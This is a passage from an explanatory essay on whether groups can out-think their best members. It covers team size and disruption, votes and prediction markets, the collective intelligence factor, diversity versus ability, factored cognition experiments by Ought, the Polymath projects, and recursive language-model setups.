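Gut and Goldman also describe research that found that growth slightly helped teams of fewer than 20 people and hurt larger ones. Data on commercial software mostly showed no clear effect. Among small open-source projects, the most productive tended to be those where a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended something similar, a "surgical team" in which a few experts write most of the code and everyone else supports them. Krush's role in the 1999 chess game was fairly similar.

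People can also reduce the need to coordinate by taking on different roles. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) describes a guessing game whose players learn only how the whole group did. Larger groups of people did worse, but a higher proportion of their players kept the same guess throughout a game, which left fewer people to coordinate.

### Whether large teams have fewer new ideas

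A large team could get a great deal done and still be bad at finding new directions. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), looked for this in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a *disruption index*, which compares the later papers that cite a given paper alone with those that also cite its sources:

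$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}.$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite both, and $N_R$ is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score of 1 means the paper has completely displaced the work it built on, and a score of −1 means later papers always cite it together with that work.

Larger teams got more citations but scored lower on disruption. As team size rose from one to fifty members, the average disruption score fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), a lone author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most cited 5 percent of papers, and 72 percent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two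 thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject, which made it less likely that the effect arose simply because original people prefer to work in small groups.

The finding has been disputed ever since. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that reference lists have grown longer over the years, which lowers disruption scores, and that teams have grown larger too. After allowing for this, it found that disruption rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between two authors and 25.

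Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that this analysis counted only the first five years of citations, and that small teams' work takes longer to gain recognition. They reproduced the positive result with a five-year limit, but found a negative one when they counted ten years or more.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle whether larger teams are less disruptive by running every version of the analysis they considered sound. They kept 60 of an initial 320 versions, all of which compared each author's papers with one another, controlled for citation counts and covered at least ten years. In 58 of the 60, larger teams were less disruptive by a statistically significant margin. But the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5 percent of a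 standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was six times as large.

Most recently, Huang and Xie (2026) challenged the index itself in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They point out that a paper with many references will score low almost automatically, because later authors are more likely to cite at least one of them, and that larger teams cite more references. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted two years of citations or thirty.

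They also built a new measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The measure rose from 0.19 for lone authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. In their tests, it ranked papers that had won prizes or similar recognition above ordinary ones 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the prize, compared with 26 to 79 percent for the old index. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers.

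This seriously weakens the original claim but doesn't establish the opposite one. Huang and Xie warn that their result isn't causal, since different kinds of people may join large teams, and large teams may have more money or work on different topics. Comparing papers by the same author helps address differences in who joins large teams, and in Leibel and Bornmann's analysis this choice favoured small teams more than any other choice did. The new measure also tends to rise with a paper's citation count. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both get more than their share of citations, so the measure may partly reflect fame.

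Team size seems to have little to do with how original a paper is. That weakens the case that large groups suppress new ideas, but it isn't evidence that groups have ideas their best member couldn't have had alone. Six people can sign a paper whose central idea came from one of them, while the others ran the experiments that showed it was right.

### Turning serial work into parallel work

People have often got around these limits, which is a reason to doubt that they are permanent. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony needed enormous tables of logarithms, which had looked like a job for skilled mathematicians. He had a few mathematicians choose the formulas so that dozens of people who needed little more than addition and subtraction could fill in the numbers in parallel.

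*Modular design*, building something from parts with fixed interfaces, does the same for engineering. Without an agreed interface, the wing team may have to wait for the engine team to finish. With one, both teams can work at the same time. This lowers $s$ in Amdahl's law, which helps a large group far more than hiring does. If a thousand people cut the serial share of a job from 10 percent to 1 percent, they finish in about a ninth of the time, whereas recruiting everyone else on Earth and leaving the share at 10 percent would save less than 1 percent of the time.

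Standards extend this to people who have never met, because a company can build a part to fit a published standard without talking to whoever makes the other parts. *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes the origin of REST, a set of principles for how programs communicate over the web. REST was mostly the work of two people, Roy Fielding and his adviser Dick Taylor, and larger teams later refined and standardised it. The two of them did the part that was hard to divide, and their result let many others work separately.

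If a thousand people communicate by reading and writing to one shared record, they need a thousand links instead of 499,500. Krush's analysis tree was such a record for the World Team, as was the shared table of events for the teams mapping the typhoon. Version control software, which stores every change to a program and helps programmers merge their edits, lets hundreds of them work on the same code at once. Reading a record still takes time, and more as it grows, but people can look up what they need without interrupting anyone.

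Organisations may have a good deal to gain from cutting unnecessary coordination. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) sorted descriptions of work by whether the tasks require people to coordinate. It estimated that 24 to 32 percent of coordination costs are avoidable on a large list of individual work activities, and 42 to 57 percent on a list of team-level processes. These are upper bounds, because they assume that organisations now coordinate as heavily on tasks that don't need it as on tasks that do.

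All of this strongly suggests that the present list of serial tasks is not final. But before people can share a task, somebody has to find the right way to divide it, which usually requires understanding the whole task. A few people did this for REST and for de Prony's tables. A division can also hide better designs. For example, some engineers have proposed aircraft whose wings and body merge into a single shape, and a company with separate departments for wings and fuselages might miss that design.

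Some tasks may be impossible to divide well. People have played Go for well over two thousand years, and better players could win honour and money, but no one has found a way for a crowd to share the work of choosing a move.

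## Pooling judgements through votes, markets and discussion

A group can *pool* its members' judgements into a single answer instead of choosing one member's answer or dividing up the work. The pooled answer may match none of the members' own. If a jar holds 100 sweets and two people guess 90 and 120, their average of 105 is closer than either guess, because one guessed too low and the other too high. If both had guessed too high, at 110 and 130, their average of 120 would have been worse than the better guess. Unlike selection, pooling doesn't require anyone to know whose answer is best.

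Let $x_i$ be each person's estimate, $\bar{x}$ the average estimate and $\theta$ the true value. Then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the *diversity prediction theorem*. The last term measures how much the guesses differ and can't be negative, so the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error.

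Whether the average also beats the best member depends largely on how correlated people's errors are. Suppose nobody is biased, each person's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$. If $\sigma$ is 10 and errors are independent, the average of a hundred people's estimates has a typical error of 1, which beats an unusually good member whose typical error is 3. If the correlation is 0.25, the average's typical error is about 5, and that member beats the group however many people join.

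### Majority votes and shared errors

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet found in 1785 that errors can cancel in votes too. His *jury theorem*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of each other, and that each is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. For an odd number of voters $n$, the majority is right with probability

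$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches certainty.

If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, about 61 of them vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 98 percent of the time. The group therefore beats an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, and about 40 such voters would match that expert. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time, so it would be better to let any one of them decide.

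Independence is the weak point, because even when a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, they may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same mistaken theory or sat in the same noisy room. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

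For example, suppose the evidence misleads people one time in ten. Each juror is right 40 percent of the time when the evidence is misleading and 62 percent of the time when it isn't, or about 60 percent overall. The last column of the table shows how often the majority is right.

| Voters | Independent, each right 60% | Independent, each right 40% | Same evidence, misleading one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
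| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% |

Up to about a dozen jurors, the shared evidence hardly matters. After that, extra jurors mostly make the group more certain of whatever the evidence suggests, including when it is wrong. One person with better evidence, who is right 95 percent of the time, would outdo any number of these jurors. (The World Team's losing pawn move against Kasparov was a shared error too, since most voters were following the same advice.)

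The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but that even huge groups are not infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem with this more modest conclusion. Their version assumes, roughly, that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones.

Majority voting also gives everyone the same weight. When errors are independent, the ideal weight for a voter who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so someone who is right 90 percent of the time should have more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60 percent of the time. A group can use these weights if it knows its members' track records, but often it doesn't.

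### Prediction markets

A *prediction market* gives people a reason to weight their own judgements by how much they know. They trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 55 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance expects to make 15 cents on each one. Their buying pushes the price towards their estimate. People who know little have reason to stay out, and people who are often wrong lose money, which reduces their influence on the price.

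These markets have a good record on public events. *Prediction markets*, on Jason Collins's blog, cites research finding that the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on US presidential elections, beat professional polls 74 percent of the time. Polls are fairly easy to beat, though, because they measure how people would vote today and aren't really forecasts.

At best, a market can be *epistemically efficient*, with no errors that anyone could have predicted. Its estimates can still be far off, as Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* points out. Share prices sometimes crash, but anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 percent moves in the shares of America's biggest companies a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken, because other traders would already have acted on the same reasoning. A market that was efficient relative to all its traders would forecast at least as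 well as the best of them, and probably better, since its prices would also reflect what the others knew.

*Instrumental efficiency*, the same idea applied to plans, is much rarer. Modern chess programs have it relative to ordinary players, who should assume that a program's apparent blunder is a good move they don't understand. According to Arbital, no known agent has it relative to all humans outside very limited domains.

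### What happened when companies tried markets

Prediction markets inside companies have worked fairly well, even though they have few traders and small prizes, and some of the traders may want the forecast to come out a particular way. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries and found that they improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25 percent. Because the comparison is with experts rather than average employees, this is some of the better evidence that pooling can beat a group's best members, but it isn't conclusive, since a company's designated expert may not have been its best forecaster.

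The markets also had biases. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google's markets were too optimistic, especially on days when the company's share price was rising, and that new employees tended to take the optimistic side of trades. People who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated trades. They may have shared errors, but they would also trade alike if they shared good information.

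*Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) reported the results from the three companies. The economist Robin Hanson replied that it depended on what "worked" meant, because the companies had discontinued the markets (Information Transfer Economics, 2015). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Google's first market, Prophit, wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Employees started a second one, Gleangen, in 2020. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024) describes how it produced plenty of forecasts that were hard to turn into something decision-makers could use. A manager who sees that a product has a 30 percent chance of launching on time still has to work out what to do about it.

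### Whether anyone can pool strategy

Arbital claims that no known method pools people's strategic ability the way markets try to pool their forecasts. For instance, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get back a nuclear reactor design that no one could improve. Outside investors can often see that a company is making a mistake, but the mistake may continue for years because they usually have no way to profit from fixing it. When they spot a mispriced share, by contrast, they can profit by trading until the error is gone. One exception is activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company and press for changes, but this is expensive, so it corrects only big mistakes.

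The claim needs some qualification, because a choice between known strategies can be turned into a forecast. A board considering a merger, for example, could open one market on what the company's shares will be worth in a year if the merger goes ahead, and another on what they will be worth if it doesn't. It would later cancel all trades in the market whose condition wasn't met. If the shares trade at $60 in the first market and $50 in the second, traders expect the company to be worth more with the merger. Hanson has proposed running governments in a similar way, which he calls *futarchy*. Arbital also mentions conditional markets, and notes that most corporations don't even try them.

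Conditional markets have serious limits. A conditional price reflects both the effects of an action and the circumstances in which the company would take it. If the board would replace its chief executive only in a crisis, the share price conditional on replacement will be low, even if replacement is a good idea. Strategies also consist of many decisions, and ten decisions with three options each make 59,049 possible plans, far too many to have a well-traded market for each. Most importantly, someone has to think of a plan before anybody can bet on it.

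So Arbital is right that nobody has a way to pool the work of devising a strategy, but it goes too far if it means that pooling can't help with strategy at all. A company could let anyone propose a plan and use markets to compare the most promising ones. This would help the company recognise good ideas, at least where the results come soon enough for traders to care.

Voting on strategy could easily do harm. *The more the merrier?* studied groups working on strategic problems and found that large groups may not be better when a problem is complex and its right answer is hard to demonstrate. This may be because most people will be wrong on a hard enough problem and, by Condorcet's theorem, adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

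An organisation that falls short of efficiency isn't necessarily weak, however. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital's entry that almost none of the things that make superintelligence interesting require being smarter than people in every way, though that would be enough for many of them.

### When majority beliefs contradict each other

Strategies depend on many linked beliefs, which creates a further problem called the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if demand is strong and the factory can build it.

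| | Demand is strong | The factory can build it | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. Better voting rules can't fully solve this. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can do four things at once: accept any combination of individually consistent views, give all members equal influence, decide each question by applying the same rule to members' answers to that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of beliefs.

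The usual remedy is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, which can make a group far more accurate. Suppose each of 101 directors is right about each premise 60 percent of the time, independently, and that both premises are in fact true. Majorities get both premises right about 96 percent of the time. But only 36 percent of directors, on average, believe both, so a direct vote would approve the launch less than 1 percent of the time. The direct vote would almost always reject the launch, whatever the facts were. A board that votes on the premises has to be willing to act against the wishes of most of its members.

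Markets can partly avoid the dilemma because traders can make a risk-free profit from inconsistent prices. If a contract on strong demand and a contract on a capable factory each cost 70 cents, a contract on both should cost at least 40. If it costs 30, a trader can buy it, sell the other two and make at least 10 cents whatever happens. But someone has to set up a contract on the combination first, and a strategy involves very many combinations.

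### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People in organisations mostly pool their judgements by talking. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether some small groups are generally better at thinking together than others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, general intelligence or *g*, typically accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores. Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor, *c*, in groups' scores.

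In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, and then played draughts against a computer. One factor, called *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores on the tasks, and the next largest for 18 percent. A group's *c* score had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it played against the computer. The correlation was only 0.18 for the average intelligence of the group's members and 0.13 for the intelligence of its most intelligent member, and neither was statistically significant. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results.

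Across both studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the highest scorer's. It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and in groups that shared the conversation more evenly. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the emotion-reading test.

The first study had only 40 groups, too few to show that members' intelligence mattered little. Its measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47, and earlier meta-analyses had found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average intelligence and group performance.

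Later studies cast doubt on whether *c* exists. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined results from 857 groups and found that *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, half what the first study had found. The correlation for members' average intelligence was even lower, at 0.06, but came from only five samples. They also found that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce *c* had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from six samples and found no support for a general factor. In studies by Bates and Gupta, members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups.

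The strongest evidence for *c* is in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, where Riedl and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,356 groups and again found a single factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the members' individual skill. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that this analysis covered only studies that used the same online set of tests, and left out others whose results mostly conflicted with it. In their own experiment with 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the data better than one, although 29 groups are too few to settle much.

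Even if *c* is real, it shows only that some groups are consistently better than others, not that any group thinks better than its best member would alone. *Collective intelligence in teams* describes separate research on "synergy", which comes closer to addressing this because it examines what a group gains from its members working together.

### Diversity and ability

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument that a group's mix of people can matter more than their ability, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, simple programs searched a circle of 2,000 points for the one with the highest value. Each program had three step sizes between 1 and 20, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a better point. It stopped when none of the three helped, and another program could then continue from there.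 A team of ten programs chosen at random did better than a team of the ten that did best alone.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result, and her data suggest a simple explanation. In the run she describes in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), three of the ten best programs used the same steps of 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. The ten best had 10 different step sizes between them, while a random team she lists had 19 of the possible 20, so the random team had nearly twice as many step sizes to try when it got stuck.

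Thompson concluded instead that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness and not of diversity. She built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than a typical random team. But that measure counts the step sequences 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, so it doesn't capture how many different steps a team has.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page summarised as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how it works using four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, from worst to best. One person can improve a to b and c to d, but can't improve b. Another can only improve b to c. The first is better on average but gets stuck at b when starting from a. By taking turns, they can go from a to b, then c, then d, which neither could reach from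 a alone. Their abilities therefore stack, whereas ten copies of the first person would still get stuck at b.

Thompson objected that the theorem is trivial because it compares a group so large that it almost certainly contains every kind of problem solver with a group made up entirely of copies of the best one. In her example, the first group is 50 random picks from six kinds, and the second is the best 50 out of 10,000 such picks, which are almost certain to be 50 copies of the same solver. Romaniega replaced the clones, which real employers never choose between, and other unrealistic assumptions, and derived the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. According to *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, diversity may sometimes beat ability, but Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

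Two other assumptions matter more for the question of how far people can combine. The first is that everyone in the model agrees on which solutions are better and never makes one worse, so the group has no trouble recognising good ideas. The second is that someone can improve any solution the group reaches unless it is already the best. This assumes that no problem is beyond the group, which is what is in dispute.

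### Where pooling beats the best individual

Pooling is most likely to beat the best individual when many people each know something relevant, their errors are fairly independent and nobody is far ahead of the rest. A company's sales forecasts are a good example, because salespeople, engineers and accountants know different things that affect them. High and low errors can also cancel when people estimate a quantity, but not when they produce a proof or a design. Averaging two reactor designs would probably produce one that doesn't work. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity matters more than individual ability in estimation tasks, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems.

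On those harder problems, a group gains little by combining finished answers. It could still get further than its best member if people improve on each other's partial solutions, as in Romaniega's example, but only if the problem can be solved in steps that are each within some member's ability.

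## Whether small steps by many people add up to deep understanding

Nobody knows whether every hard problem breaks into steps that some member of a group could take. If so, a large enough group could in principle solve problems far too hard for its best member. But some ideas may come only to a person who has the whole problem in mind at once, in which case a group can have them only if one of its members can.

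*Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that a group can do hard thinking by splitting it into small tasks for people who each see only a part. This is more demanding than ordinary division of labour. A wing engineer has spent years learning about wings and knows that the company is building an airliner. Under factored cognition, someone could help solve a physics problem without knowing that their task had anything to do with physics.

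### Delegating questions to copies

Paul Christiano's version of the idea, *capability amplification*, starts with one person who has an assistant. By asking it easier questions, she can answer one that is too hard for the assistant alone. Suppose she wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. She asks how people measure solubility, and the assistant tells her they see how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

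Suppose the assistants can delegate too, and that they are all copies of the same person with one day to work. The copy at the top splits the main question into sub-questions and gives each to a fresh copy, who may split it again. At the bottom, the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Each copy above the bottom then combines the answers to its sub-questions, without seeing the work behind them, and passes the result up. If each of these copies asks ten sub-questions and there are six levels of delegation, 1,111,111 copies work on the problem, and none of them reads more than ten answers.

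Christiano wanted to use this to train AI. An AI would learn to imitate the whole group, and copies of it would then serve as the assistants in a more capable group. The one-day limit comes from this plan, because researchers can record many examples of a person's work over one day but few of a person's work over ten years. Whether the group would keep its members' good intentions is a separate question from whether it would be cleverer than they are.

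### From algebra to Hessian-free optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubted that small steps by many people would add up to deep understanding. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagined agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can understand algebra by the end of a day, and then stop existing. He asked how any number of them could invent *Hessian-free optimisation*. This method of training neural networks uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, without writing out the Hessian, the huge matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature.

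For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table has a trillion entries. The method avoids it because training needs only the product of the table $H$ with some direction $v$, which one can estimate from two slopes:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla f(w + \epsilon v) - \nabla f(w)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $f$ is the network's error, $w$ is its current settings, $\nabla f$ is the slope and $\epsilon$ is a small number. People who know only arithmetic could calculate the right-hand side from a list of instructions, just as de Prony's workers filled in tables of logarithms. Yudkowsky asks how they could come up with the instructions. Acceleration gives people a feel for second derivatives, but he chose Hessian-free optimisation because he thought no metaphor would explain it well enough for an engineer to use it. Even if one existed, he thought someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely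 to invent it.

The agents are sure to succeed if they act as a computer running the right program. People who follow fixed rules for reading and writing symbols can carry out any program by hand, including, in principle, one for a superintelligent AI. But then the intelligence would come from the program, and the people would contribute no more than a computer's transistors do. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's *Chinese room*, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A group that needs somebody else to write its rulebook hasn't become intelligent by combining its members.

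Yudkowsky also understood the plan as starting with agents less intelligent than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent "fire or the wheel". The one-day limit probably matters more than the IQ. About a quarter of people score below 90, and over a normal lifespan they can watch each other, remember what worked and teach their children, which somebody with a single day can do very little of.

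Employees stay for years, so a company doesn't have this problem in such an extreme form. It would face something similar if an idea took more learning than anyone can fit into a career.

### Whether knowledge can be spread over many people

Christiano accepted these as legitimate difficulties. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. As he saw it, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be broken down into parts, and they should settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment.

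In the comments, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist who thought for a year. The group would have more than 1,900 years of thinking time, so it could waste 99.9 percent of it and still have more than a year left. The sceptic conceded that the group could probably match the lone scientist, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week.

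The length of a turn could matter so much because each person first has to learn what earlier people found. Suppose each person works for time $T$ and needs time $c$ to catch up. Then $N$ people do $N(T-c)$ of new work if $T$ is longer than $c$, and none otherwise. With a five-day week and two days of catching up, each person adds three days of new work. If turns last only ten minutes, nobody adds any, however many people there are. Catching up also takes longer as results accumulate, unless someone spends time condensing them. The sceptic pointed to a story on the blog Slate Star Codex about alchemists whose progress depends on how much of their art one person can learn in a lifetime.

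Christiano suggested a way round this. If a theory consists of two constraints, A and B, one person could be responsible for A and another for B, so nobody would have to learn the whole theory. To check whether an observation fits the theory, the group would ask both of them.

That works for checking a theory, but it is less clear how the group would think of one. If a field has a thousand relevant facts, they form 499,500 pairs, and a large group could look at every pair. If a discovery depends on seeing how ten of the facts fit together, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, too many for the group to check. An expert relies on trained intuition to pick out a few that look promising. Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, had argued that this intuition may be encoded in a person's brain in a way that works only when that person considers the whole problem.

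Christiano replied that people can divide among themselves anything they can state formally, because intuition is only a faster way to reach what the formal steps would reach. This may be true in principle but of little use to a human organisation. If intuition cuts the work by a factor of a trillion, a group without it would need more people than exist.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a research non-profit, tried to test factored cognition on people. From September to November 2018, it ran a relay in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each programmer had ten minutes to read the notes and code left by earlier ones, add something and hand over to somebody new. Each puzzle would have taken one of these programmers, working alone, 20 to 90 minutes.

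The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people worked for nearly seven hours in total and failed to find a mistake in one line of code. One participant recalled that reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

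This is only weak evidence against factored cognition, because the players put in just 48 hours altogether, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One person working alone might also have failed to solve many of the puzzles in 72 minutes each. The players were new to this way of working, and Ought didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone. The experiment does show that catching up can take much of a short turn, and that much depends on someone dividing the problem well.

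### Judging arguments one piece at a time

Ought also had people break tasks into trees of sub-questions, as Christiano had described. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any task complex enough to be interesting needed an extremely large tree. In March 2019 the researchers therefore switched to breaking down the evaluation of answers. Evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one, as when checking a finished sudoku rather than solving it.

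In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review and proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each one, a new judge had to decide in the same way which expert had answered it honestly. One tree of questions went on for more than two months, with 22 people and 195 assignments, and never produced an answer.

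Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. The researchers had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but concluded that a few people needed to concentrate on devising them. So a project meant to do without anyone who saw the whole came to rely on a few people to work out how to organise the rest.

In a later experiment with small trees, Ought (2020) had experts write 24 true and 25 false claims about 49 film reviews and support each claim with a short argument. Judges saw one step of an argument at a time and never saw the review. The method accepted a claim only if every step looked sound.

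Judges who saw only the claims did no better than guessing. With two-level arguments, the method classified 69 percent of claims correctly. Only one of the 11 claims it accepted was false, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the data. The same procedure gave 55 percent for the claims alone, so the method got only seven more of the 49 claims right with the arguments. With other reasonable cut-offs, accuracy fell to 59 or 55 percent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

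The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult immature adults. Anybody who read the whole review could tell they were adults, for instance because one had graduated from college, but the expert arguing against the claim couldn't fit the evidence into a short quotation. In other cases, a reviewer conveyed an opinion over a whole paragraph without stating it in any single sentence. Larger trees might fix this, as Ought expected. But one person could read these single-page reviews in a few minutes, and a scientific theory would presumably be much harder to divide.

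In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano concluded from experiments with physics questions that experts are often justified in beliefs they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

In 2018, Christiano forecast that good demonstrations of people dividing up such hard tasks would probably come within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he replied that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and could find no later ones. These experiments were small and exploratory, so they don't refute factored cognition, but they offer little support for it.

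### Mathematics in public

The *Polymath* projects had more success with a looser form of collaboration. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem by posting many small ideas in public. He proposed looking for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, whose known proof used advanced methods from another field. The theorem concerns noughts and crosses on boards with many dimensions. Roughly, it states that marking any fixed fraction of the squares, however small, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions.

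Work began on 1 February. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The proof was correct, and they published it under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath.

This is better evidence for stacking than any of Ought's experiments, because the participants quickly solved a real research problem by building on each other's partial ideas. But it isn't factored cognition, because everyone could see the whole problem and everything anyone had written about it. Gowers and another leading participant, Terence Tao, had also both won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and nobody knows how long either would have taken alone.

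A later project shows more clearly what the group added. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million. A Polymath project improved his argument piece by piece and lowered that bound to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that lowered it to 600 (Tao found a similar one independently). By 2014 the group had combined Maynard's idea with its own and reached 246. The group was very good at improving a method once someone had found it, but the two biggest new ideas came from individuals.

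The division of labour is sometimes more even. An earlier Polymath project on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences of plus and minus ones, stalled without a proof. In 2015 a reader's comment on Tao's blog suggested a connection with another problem he was working on. Tao then solved the discrepancy problem using a simplification that the Polymath group had found and a recent theorem by two other mathematicians. He put the final proof together himself, but he might not have found it without the others' contributions.

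### Language models as short-lived workers

Language models are well suited to testing factored cognition. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a fresh copy has no record of what other copies did, so each copy resembles one of Yudkowsky's one-day agents. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) presents models that pass a subtask to a copy of themselves and get back only the answer, which is the arrangement Christiano described.

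The largest such test used a children's puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take $2^{20}-1$ moves, or just over a million. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose each move using separate calls to a small model, giving it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They repeated the call for a move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

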